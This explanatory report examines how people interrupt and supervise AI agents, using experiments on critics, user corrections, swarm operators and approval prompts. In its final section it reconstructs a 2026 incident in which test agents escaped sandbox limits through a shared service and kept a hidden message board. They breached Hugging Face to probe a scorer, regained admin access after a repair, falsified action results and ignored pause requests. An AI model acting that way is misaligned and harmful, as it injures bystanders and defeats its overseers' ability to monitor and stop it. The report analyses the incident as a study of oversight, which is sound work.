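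Dividing the files makes it easier to find what the stopped agent changed. But the division covers only writes, and agents still depend on what they read. In the cluster example, the two agents never wrote to the same service, and the result was still wrong.

Agents that work on separate copies are probably the easiest to stop. Their work is committed only when it is merged, and until then the overseer can discard one agent's work without affecting any other's. But this method had the lowest scores in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so a developer who chooses the method that finishes the most work may get one that is harder to interrupt. Separate copies also work only for things that software can copy. A bank can give an agent a copy of its records for planning, but entering a payment in the copy doesn't transfer any money.

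Version checks would not prevent the half-finished rename, because each of the three writes was valid when the agent made it, but they could help with the repair. If the overseer restores the old files through the same checked editor, their version numbers go up. Any agent that has read the new names then gets a rejection the next time it writes, so it learns about the reversal even if nobody tells it. If she restores the files by shell command instead, STORM might not warn the other agents in time.

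A paused agent may keep its locks on files, and any other agent that needs those files then has to wait until the pause ends. If the software releases the locks instead, other agents can read the half-finished work. The overseer would want to know which of these her software does before pausing an agent.

CoAgent provides most of what stopping an agent requires, since its tools can reverse most changes until the agent commits. However, Lyu and colleagues' proof that the result is correct assumes that every agent finishes its task, and it covers only the state after all agents have finished writing and dealt with their notices. That state resembles Kramer and Magee's quiescence, and a sudden stop can come at any point before the agents reach it. In the cluster example, a stop during the 6.4 seconds of repair would have left the trial copy on the bad version. Stopping a high-ranked agent could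 also leave every lower-ranked agent's payments and emails waiting for it to finish, unless the software removes the stopped agent from the order.

An agent is more likely to be thinking than writing when a stop arrives. If each of the five edits takes a tenth of a second and the agent thinks for 30 seconds before each one, the stop will almost always come between edits. The agent looks idle and no tool is running, but the rename is incomplete. Yang and colleagues raise a similar issue for software that stops agents automatically. If another agent's change has made a plan out of date, the software can interrupt the agent while it is thinking or let it finish and then reject the result. Interrupting early saves computing time, but somebody has to decide whether the agent restarts from the beginning, resumes from a checkpoint or continues with only part of its record.

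### Corrections from a critic model

Collisions give an overseer reason to intervene, but intervening can also make an agent fail. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues tested this in *The Intervention Paradox* (February 2026) with a critic, a small language model that watched another agent work and predicted whether it would fail. The software intervened when the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, at most three times in a task of up to 15 actions. It either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

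The critic was accurate by the usual measure. Given one example from a run that would fail and one from a run that would succeed, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. But intervening often lowered the agents' success rates. The table shows each agent's success rate without intervention and with its best of four intervention settings.

| Agent's model | 100 research questions (HotPotQA) | 30 assistant tasks (GAIA) | 202 simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) |
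|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% to 54.7% | 18.9% to 14.5% | 5.8% to 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% to 70.3% | 34.4% to 31.1% | 14.7% to 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% to 38.5% | 46.7% to 16.7% | 16.1% to 16.6% |

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or ruin one that would have succeeded. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

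$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

so intervention helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In a 50-task trial of Qwen on the household tasks, $p$ was about 89%, $r$ 12% and $d$ 56%. The threshold was therefore about 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of roughly 4.5 percentage points. Intervention ruined more than half of the runs that would have succeeded without it, but there were so few of these that it still helped overall.

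With MiniMax, interventions ruined 7.3 runs for every one they rescued. On the research questions, they rescued roughly four runs per 100 and ruined 29. Intervention would have helped only if MiniMax had failed at least about 81% of the questions alone, but it failed 36%.

A better critic could avoid the ruined runs, but it couldn't make the agent better at using a correction. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that if the software undid actions only in runs that were going to fail, success on the research questions would rise by 4.0 points with MiniMax, 4.7 with GLM and 7.7 with Qwen. Running each question twice and always picking the better answer would add between 6.7 and 11 points. That alternative suits research questions, but not actions such as bank payments, which can't be made twice to keep the better result.

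The critic's accuracy mattered little. Qwen answered 57% of the research questions alone and 51% with the critic. It answered 49% when the software intervened at random, but as often as the critic did. With a rule that allowed interventions only after the fifth step, it answered 53%. Nearly all the runs that interventions ruined were interrupted in the first two steps, when the agent already had a correct answer. After one rejection, the agent often abandoned that answer and started an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions until none were left.

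Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in the first two steps, but this advice doesn't apply to every task. Early intervention was harmful in their experiments because the questions were often nearly solved at the start. By contrast, stopping a rent transfer does the least harm at the beginning, before the debit has posted. In general, the harm from intervening depends on how close the agent is to finishing correctly, which the overseer may not know.

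They also suggest estimating $p$, $r$ and $d$ by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without intervention before relying on it. That seems sensible and takes little effort. But if the agent succeeds in only 11% of tasks, 50 tasks will contain about five successes, so the estimate of $d$ will be rough. The trial would also have to use the bank's own agents and tasks, because the same critic had almost no effect on one model's performance and badly harmed another's.

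A human supervisor might do better than this critic because she could explain what was wrong. The standard warning was only that failure was likely. Replacing it with a more detailed explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without any intervention, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. But neither explanation contained facts that the agent lacked, and a person's correction usually would.

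### Users who change their minds

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied corrections that contain new facts. They rewrote 165 tasks on websites modelled on real ones, including a shop, a forum and a map, so that the user changes the request partway through by adding a requirement, correcting a mistake or retracting a detail. In the main experiments, the user's message arrived 60% of the way through the agent's original run, and the agent continued from where it was.

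When users added a requirement, the results for the six models were:

| Model | Succeeded only with the message | Succeeded only without it | Overall success with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 tasks | 1 task | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | 4 | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 3 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35 | 5 | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 2 | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 27 | 5 | 22% |

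In total, the messages rescued 271 runs and ruined 20, or nearly 14 rescued for each one ruined. With the critic, MiniMax had 7.3 runs ruined for each one rescued. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, which Zou and colleagues designed so that an agent was likely to fail without the message. Still, the contrast suggests that the content of an intervention matters a great deal, and that poor results from a critic with no new information shouldn't discourage a person who has some from intervening.

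The agents succeeded in 105 runs without the message, but 20 of those, about a fifth, failed when it arrived. Some of these failures may be chance, since a model can succeed once and fail the next time with the same input, but a useful correction can still do interruption harm.

Most of the agents that recovered did so within about ten actions. Agents that still failed usually used more text than they would have without the message. Haiku used an extra 2,600 tokens on average in runs that failed with or without the message. If an agent hasn't made progress ten actions after a correction, an overseer could take that as a rough sign that waiting longer is unlikely to help, at least on tasks like these.

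One failure particularly relevant to shared work is acknowledging a correction without acting on it. A user asked for walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip started at a place called Randyland. An agent could acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the website's form, and so report times for the wrong route. A successful agent changed the form and recalculated the route. Likewise, if the bank's overseer corrects an account number, she should check the pending payment itself, because the agent's reply shows only that the correction reached its record.

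Several corrections in a row usually helped when each added a necessary fact. Opus's success rate rose from 21% with one message to 42% with three. DeepSeek's rose from 12% to 21% with the second message, then fell slightly with the third, possibly because the latest message interfered with an earlier one. Even the best model finished fewer than half of the tasks that needed three messages. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle such corrections better.

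### Stopping one of two colliding agents

In the collision experiments, nobody stops an agent, and the two interruption studies have only one agent each, so none of them can measure how stopping one agent affects others acting on the same things. Zou and colleagues tested only changes to the request, so their results don't show whether an agent would obey a simple order to stop.

The timeline from the cluster shows what an experiment combining both might find. Suppose an overseer intervenes in the run without coordination, her command takes effect immediately, and the other agent continues as recorded.

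| Intervention | State of the cluster afterwards |
|---|---|
| Stop the release agent at second 5 | The three services are repaired and there is no trial copy |
| Stop the release agent at second 7 | The three services are repaired, but the trial copy is on the bad version |
| Stop the repair agent at second 7 | The three services and the trial copy are all on the bad version |
| Pause the release agent from second 5 to second 9 | The trial copy is on the bad version unless the agent reads geo's version again |

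Stopping the release agent can prevent the fault, but stopping it two seconds later, at second 7, leaves the fault in place, so the overseer would also have to repair the trial copy. After a pause, the release agent may resume and make the same mistake because its record still contains the old version. The pause carries this risk even though it looks like the most careful option, since it keeps the agents apart until the repair is finished. Software that told a resuming agent what had changed, as CoAgent does for a running one, might prevent the repeated mistake.

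Lyu and colleagues have ten colliding pairs of tasks and written checks for their results, so researchers could repeat the runs and stop agents at different moments. They would need a new definition of success, because the current checks require both agents to finish. The new checks could test whether the remaining agent's work is correct and whether a person can complete or undo the stopped agent's work without breaking the remaining agent's. The experiment could also compare stopping one agent with freezing both, which would give measured values for interruption harm to replace some of those assumed in the earlier cost model.

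## Studies of people who supervise many machines

The overseer in the cluster example watches only two agents. Someone watching ten may be looking at the wrong one when a fault begins, and she cannot intervene until she notices the fault, however quickly her software carries out a command.

### How many machines one person can handle

Researchers in human-robot interaction estimate this limit from two quantities. Neglect time ($NT$) is how long a machine works acceptably alone. Interaction time ($IT$) is how long each intervention takes, including the time the operator needs to work out what the machine is doing. Together they give the fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise:

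$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If a machine can work alone for 10 minutes and each intervention takes 2, an operator can attend to five others before returning to the first, so she can supervise six machines.

With six machines she has no time to spare, since each needs 2 minutes in every 12. If one intervention takes longer than usual, or two machines need help at once, a machine has to wait. It also waits if she hasn't noticed that it needs help. A corrected formula adds this waiting time ($WT$) to the interaction time:

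$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

One minute of waiting lowers the number of machines an operator can supervise from 6 to 4.3, which rounds down to four. With four machines, she is busy for 8 minutes in every 13, so she has some time for unexpected problems.

The formula treats all waiting alike. A robot that stands idle for a minute loses a minute of work, but a fee agent that overcharges customers by $300 a second does $18,000 of harm in the same time. The bank would have to base the number of agents on how much harm it can tolerate during a wait, and that number could be far lower than the formula allows.

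The formula also assumes that the machines work independently. Suppose each intervention leaves one other agent with half-finished work, which takes another two minutes to sort out. The real interaction time is then four minutes, and even without any waiting, the fan-out falls from six to three. An estimate based on agents tested one at a time would leave out the extra two minutes.

Making the machines more autonomous raises neglect time, but Hussein and colleagues note that a highly autonomous robot also gains less from human help. A larger fan-out may therefore mean that each intervention achieves less.

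The number of machines can also change while a person is supervising them, for instance when an agent hands work to several new agents. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes two online studies in which the size of a drone swarm changed, in small steps in one study and in large jumps in the other. Participants had to identify the colour of a drone that had disappeared and rate their own workload. These measures can show when people lose track of a swarm, but not whether they would give a command at the right time.

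### Timing commands to a swarm

The models of neglect benevolence showed that a swarm may do better if its operator waits a while before intervening. Walker and colleagues tested how people handle this in their 2012 experiment on communication delays. Each of 21 participants steered 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so keeping the swarm together helped.

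After ten minutes of training, each participant did the task under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the picture on the screen was 10 seconds old. The third had the same delays, but the screen also showed a prediction of where each robot would be.

| Average per participant | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
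| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| How well connected the swarm was (higher is better) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

With a delay, participants gave fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues count this as evidence of neglect benevolence, because each command had longer to take effect. But participants also found fewer targets, so the better connection didn't make up for outdated information. We can't tell from the experiment how much they would have gained by choosing to wait while having up-to-date information.

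The prediction seems to have helped, since the number of targets found with it did not differ significantly from the number found without a delay. With 21 participants, though, a modest difference could easily go undetected.

Participants also used different strategies. Some often told the robots to keep a set distance from each other, which covered more ground but made the swarm's direction less accurate. Others rarely did, so their robots agreed on a direction more often but searched a smaller area. Both groups found similar numbers of targets. The best time for a command therefore depended on whether the operator wanted accuracy or coverage, and a display showing a single best time would have been wrong for some participants.

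In 2015, Nagavalli and colleagues could measure timing more directly because they knew the best moment in advance. Their participants had to redirect a swarm of robots from one formation to another and choose when to give the command. Participants learned to come close to the best time, and they did better with displays that showed the quantities on which the robots were converging. Later researchers who summarised this work added that the commands almost always came too early.

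A rough estimate of when to intervene is good enough for a swarm whose convergence time changes smoothly, but not for the bank's ledger in the earlier cost model, where freezing one second too early did more harm than freezing immediately. For the ledger, a display that shows whether the credit has posted would help an overseer more than training to estimate the time.

Laboratory tasks are usually much simpler than supervising a bank's agents. Even in *From One to Many* (2024), which used real robots, participants had a single button and had to keep up to 15 robots inside a small arena for at most five minutes. Such experiments can isolate the effect of one factor, such as a delay or the number of active robots, but they provide little evidence about an overseer who has to choose between several interventions while other people's money is at stake.

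### Faults that look like finished work

A swarm operator can see robots drifting apart, but an agent's mistake may leave nothing unusual on the screen. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes such mistakes in a computational biology laboratory. The team there was testing whether coding agents could analyse data in a way that scientists would accept.

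One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed the test. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

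In another task, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Some of the software counted video frames from zero and some from one. An agent that overlooked this could put every label on the wrong frame, and its program would still run without errors and produce a plausible graph.

The lead researcher did have one quick check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if their lines on a graph don't, something has already gone wrong. He could see this in seconds without reading the agent's log. The check would not catch a shift of one frame, because the lines would still alternate.

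Checks like this matter because reading everything takes too long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, an overseer would need half an hour to read them. With that as her interaction time, she could supervise three such groups only if each could work acceptably alone for an hour.

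The bank's equivalent of the leg graph might be a running total of money that has left one account without reaching another. It would rise during each transfer and should soon return to zero. An overseer could use it to spot a stuck credit and to choose a moment to freeze the ledger, but it would not reveal a wrong fee that the ledger had posted correctly.

The team reviewed the agents' work after each run, not continuously, so the fieldwork does not measure how quickly a person would have intervened. It also comes from experts running tests, where a mistake harmed no bystander. It does show that a capable expert can accept a faulty result even with time to check it, which makes a timely intervention during the run seem even less likely.

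### What users of coding agents do

Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cover far more people doing their ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to have all actions approved automatically. They can also interrupt a turn, the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

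| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who stay with the product long enough to become experienced may have differed from the start.

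Longer turns could also produce the increase. A user who interrupts 5% of one-minute turns steps in once every 20 minutes of work, while one who interrupts 9% of two-minute turns steps in about once every 22 minutes. So the figures don't establish that experienced users watch more closely.

Most interruptions were not clearly attempts to prevent harm. In 32%, users supplied missing technical information or corrected something, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had enough help already (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). The data don't show whether an interruption came in time or what it left unfinished.

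The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures don't measure neglect time, which ends when the agent's work stops being acceptable. A turn can last 45 minutes even if the agent made a serious mistake in the first minute, so somebody has to inspect the work to find out when neglect time ended.

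The agent also stops by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This can relieve an overseer of some monitoring, provided the agent recognises when it is uncertain. But a question can come at a bad time for other agents, for instance if the credit agent stops to ask one halfway through a transfer.

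These figures come from one company's product, used mainly for programming, and Claude itself classified the reasons and the complexity of the tasks. They show what people do when their own projects are at stake, which no laboratory task can, but they include no comparison between people who supervise one agent and people who supervise several.

### Being able to intervene at the right moment

An overseer may know that something is wrong and have a working stop button, yet have no good option. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates two conditions for a successful intervention. Oversight capability concerns whether the person has the authority, skill, willingness and understanding to act, and can coordinate with others who share the job. Intervention feasibility concerns whether the situation allows an action that would address the risk and is worth its downsides,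 including possible disruption.

In the ledger case, the two can come apart within seconds.

| | A clean freeze is not yet feasible (second 2) | A clean freeze is feasible (second 4) |
|---|---|---|
| The employee on duty may freeze the ledger | She can act, but would strand the rent | She can stop the charges with little disruption |
| She has to ask a manager first | She can't act, which happens to protect the rent | She loses the good moment while she waits for an answer |

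The distinction helps a bank decide what to fix. More training and authority would help the employee in the bottom row but would not fix the stranded rent in the top left, which needs a different ledger design or a way to hold new transfers.

Gaube and colleagues developed the framework after a 2025 research seminar and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These applications show that the framework can help find gaps in a plan, but they don't test whether people who use it intervene sooner or do less damage. The framework also doesn't specify how an overseer would learn that an intervention has become feasible. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight of systems with several agents may be infeasible, in which case developers would need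 to limit what the agents can do before the agents start.

### Approval before each action or supervision by exception

People can supervise agents by approving each action, or by letting the agents work and stepping in only when something seems wrong, which is called supervision by exception. The advantage of approval is that it can stop errors before they take effect. If the reviewer refuses a wrong charge, it never reaches the ledger and nobody has to correct it.

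But approval makes neglect time very short, because an agent can work alone only until its next request. If an agent works for 40 seconds between requests and each review takes 20 seconds, one person can keep three agents busy. With six agents, each spends half its time waiting for the person.

Frequent requests may also make people careless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if only 3% of requests were bad. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

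Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, although testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total blocked to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had a commercial interest in them. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. An employee protecting her own company's database might read more carefully. Even so, the result weakens the assumption that a person who approves an action has examined it.

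Anthropic's records of real work are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Supervision by exception avoids the queue, but someone or something must detect the fault. Passi and Singh found that even experts struggle to do this, and they warn that reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. Gaube and colleagues likewise note that people are poor at watching passively for long periods. Supervision by exception therefore solves the problem of attention only if good alerts replace constant watching.

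A rough comparison shows how good detection has to be. Let $a$ be the share of harm that reviewers prevent by refusing actions. Let $m$ be the share of harmful actions that monitoring detects, and $s$ the share of their harm that an intervention can still prevent by then. Leaving aside the costs of reviewing and interrupting, supervision by exception prevents more harm if

$$m\,s > a$$

If reviewers prevent only 13.6% of the harm and a later stop still prevents half ($s = 0.5$), monitoring has to detect just over 27% of the harmful actions to match them. If careful reviewers prevent 90%, monitoring can't match them, because it would prevent only half the harm even if it detected every harmful action. For an email or a payment that nobody can recall, $s$ is zero, so only a check beforehand can help.

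This is a reason to save human approval for the few actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic argues against rules that require approval of every action, but it advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In its usage study, only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible. A reviewer who saw only those would get eight requests per thousand actions and could give each one more attention.

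But that figure comes from looking at each action separately, which can hide dependencies between agents. For example, a debit looks reversible until someone refuses the matching credit. An automated check that examines single actions could miss this dependency too, because the debit and the refusal may each look reasonable.

The bank could reduce this risk by asking an employee to approve the whole transfer, including the credit and the email, before the debit. If the employee refuses, no money has moved yet. People also seem more willing to object at that stage, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though many may just prefer another approach. Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The agent that used one fly to represent the group did so despite having a good task description. The bank would therefore still need to check that each action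 matches the transfer its employee approved.

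## The OpenAI agent incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody approved the agents' actions individually, so OpenAI depended on noticing trouble and acting on it. Its staff had several warnings before the break-in and intervened once, but the agents were soon back online. OpenAI's August technical report gives dates, and often exact times, for these events, so we can measure the time from each warning to a stop.

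### What the agents were doing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could install software from a shared service called Artifactory. Agents began leaving notes for each other there and also used it to reach the internet.

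Two outside organisations examined the agents' behaviour: METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

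Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They had found another way to produce the answers, but expected an automated scorer to check how they had done it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

### Five warnings and one stop

Each delay in the table is measured to 17:37 on 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the test runs. The breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, when an agent first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. All times are in UTC.

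| Warning | OpenAI's response | Timing relative to the breach | Delay until the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees message-board activity and disallowed internet access | No stop reported | 46 days before | 54 days |
| 27 June: a security tool detects agents scanning the network | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 14 days before | 22 days |
| 5 July: staff open a security incident after an outage | They repair Artifactory, and evaluations resume on 7 July | 5 days before | 14 days |
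| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the breach | OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected | 5 days after | 3 days |
| 19 July, 12:03: a security tool detects unusual use of Artifactory accounts | Staff begin stopping the runs | 8 days after | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The longest delays came after somebody had noticed the problem. On 27 June, responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff thought the run could continue, but OpenAI doesn't say why. They may have mistaken an alert about suspicious activity for a normal result, because the test asked agents to attack software.

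Stopping the run that day would probably have done little interruption harm, because no customer was waiting for the agents to finish and OpenAI could have repeated the test later. Suppose that stopping and repeating it would have cost $200,000, while letting it continue could have led to $10 million of harm. With these invented figures, stopping is the better choice if the chance of that harm is above 2%, so responders didn't need to be sure the alert was serious before stopping the run.

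The table makes the decisions look easier than they were, because it includes only warnings that turned out to matter. OpenAI's security staff presumably handled many other alerts in those weeks that came to nothing. The disclosure on 16 July was a much weaker warning than the others, since OpenAI had no evidence yet that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials.

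Even the fastest response left the agents time to do damage. In the five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, they read 956 stored passwords and keys, took control of a server in OpenAI's own network and created an administrator account. Carrying out the order to stop them also took time. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July but didn't stop all work on the research model until 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

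### Why the repair in early July failed

The outage that began on 4 July gave OpenAI its best chance to prevent the breach. The agents had used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working, and staff discovered that the agents had gained administrator access. On 5 July, staff took the service offline. They removed the shared credentials that agents had misused, blocked the known route to administrator access and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. As a side effect, this erased the message board.

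Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours after the first agents in the METR and Redwood data had started running. By that afternoon, the agents had a new message board.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the communication between agents. A team had seen the activity in May, and responders had identified the board on 27 June, but this information hadn't reached the people deciding whether to resume the evaluations. They treated the incident as damage to a service, so once they had repaired it, there seemed to be no reason to keep the evaluations paused.

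The repair did not remove the causes of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could use the earlier message board, and later found that training had reinforced this kind of communication. The test also still contained impossible tasks. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

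Wijk and colleagues found further evidence that the problem didn't depend on the old messages. About five hours after the first new board appeared, an agent that didn't know about it created another, which became the main one. Since agents independently recreated the channel twice in one day, erasing it is unlikely to stop them from communicating. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach either, because OpenAI might have restarted it with the same model and tasks, as it did on 7 July.

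### Stopping agents but leaving their work

On 12 July, something close to the opposite intervention happened, apparently by accident. At about 01:30, a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them but don't know which one.

The attack slowed but didn't end, because the remaining agents still had the stolen credentials and the instructions on the board. Later that day they collected more credentials from Hugging Face's servers, and early on 13 July they downloaded some of its source code. The breach ended when Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI, locked the agents out.

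On 19 July, agents running a different research model, which had taken no part in the earlier attack, found some of the material left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had cleaned the shared action space in early July but then started the same kind of agents again. When many agents stopped on 12 July, the shared action space stayed as it was. A lasting stop required stopping the agents, cleaning the shared action space and replacing any credentials the agents had taken. OpenAI did much of this on 20 July, when it disabled 311 sections of Artifactory that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created.

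### Holds, vetoes and ignored requests to pause

The agents also tried to stop each other. They had collisions like those in the laboratory experiments, though nobody had arranged them, and developed rules to manage them. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to object to a plan. Some shared items had an owner, and other agents were supposed to let the owner act first.

These rules sometimes worked. In one case described by Wijk and colleagues, a shared file had disappeared and its owner wasn't answering. Another agent announced a countdown and replaced the file only after the countdown ended without objections. The owner later returned and thanked the other agent.

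At other times, the rules failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when none replied. Another found that somebody had changed its files despite a HOLD, so a job it had prepared would run the wrong instructions. OpenAI also quotes a complaint that one group "ignored our pause requests" and was sending updates so often that it blocked another group's queue.

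Nothing forced an agent to obey a request on the board, and agents could also mistake who had sent it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. At least one agent then seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

If an OpenAI employee had discovered the board and posted an order to stop, some agents might have obeyed, while others might have ignored the order or thought it was fake. Halting the programs that run the agents, as Perez describes, avoids this problem.

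Staff also could not rely on agents to report each other. Some agents refused to join the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But when Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts, they found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did so.

### Who bore the harm

Hugging Face suffered the most serious harm outside OpenAI. The agents ran commands on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. The company then had to investigate the attack and replace stolen credentials. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for several remedies, including $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence. That amount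 was requested to help with future attacks, so it isn't an estimate of the damage from this one.

Another bystander was a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Agents broke into an application the customer was running and used it as a base for further attacks. Modal says its own platform remained secure. The agents also stored data and tools in a customer's account at a third company, which OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

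OpenAI benefited from letting the evaluation continue, while much of the harm from delay fell on these bystanders, who couldn't stop the agents at their source. By 19 July, Hugging Face had already kept the agents out for six days, so stopping them that day mainly protected OpenAI's own network.

The later intervention also stopped more work. In June, responders were deciding about one evaluation run. After the breach, OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI describes the cost and the delays to its research as significant but gives no figure. Some of the cost and delays might have occurred anyway, since OpenAI was also tightening its safeguards because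 of the abilities of its next model, Astra.

### OpenAI's claim about its current monitoring

OpenAI uses automated monitors that read the reasoning a model writes while it works, but they didn't run on the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI claims its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about the message board, the stolen credentials and their doubts about whether the attack was allowed. A monitor wouldn't have needed to detect a subtle plan, so running the monitors OpenAI already had might have produced a useful warning.

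But OpenAI made the claim after the event. During its investigation, it used what it learned to improve its monitors' recognition of the types of behaviour in this case. Good results on the same case can't show how well the monitors would detect unfamiliar behaviour. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, although the evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 runs, staff would have had 300 false alerts to examine, and the real one might have received as little attention as the alert on 27 June.

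An alert "more than a day" before the breach of Hugging Face might also have come too late for the Modal customer. The agents first ran their own code in that customer's application at 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before the breach. An alert 30 hours before the breach would fit OpenAI's claim but come about 14 hours after the agents' code first ran there.

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. A day's notice would have left plenty of time if staff had begun stopping runs as quickly as they did on 19 July, but it would have made no difference if they had responded as they did on 27 June. OpenAI has since adopted stricter rules for pausing suspicious runs, and the value of its monitors depends heavily on whether staff follow those rules.

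The records that monitors use also have to be accurate. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the result of an action, usually as a small test. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both could be true if the monitors use different records from the ones the investigators received, but neither account settles whether they do. The agents don't seem to have tried to falsify their written reasoning, which the monitors also read.

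### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days, in three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and its own response was outside the scope. The investigators could therefore examine what the agents did to Hugging Face, but the explanations for the decision on 27 June, the failed repair and the stop on 19 July come from OpenAI. Only one of the transcripts the investigators received dated from before the repair.

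Their evidence on the attack itself is much stronger. They traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their final set of transcripts, although most transcripts lacked some activity. An earlier set contained only about 30% of the agents' activity, and they substantially revised their report after OpenAI supplied the rest.

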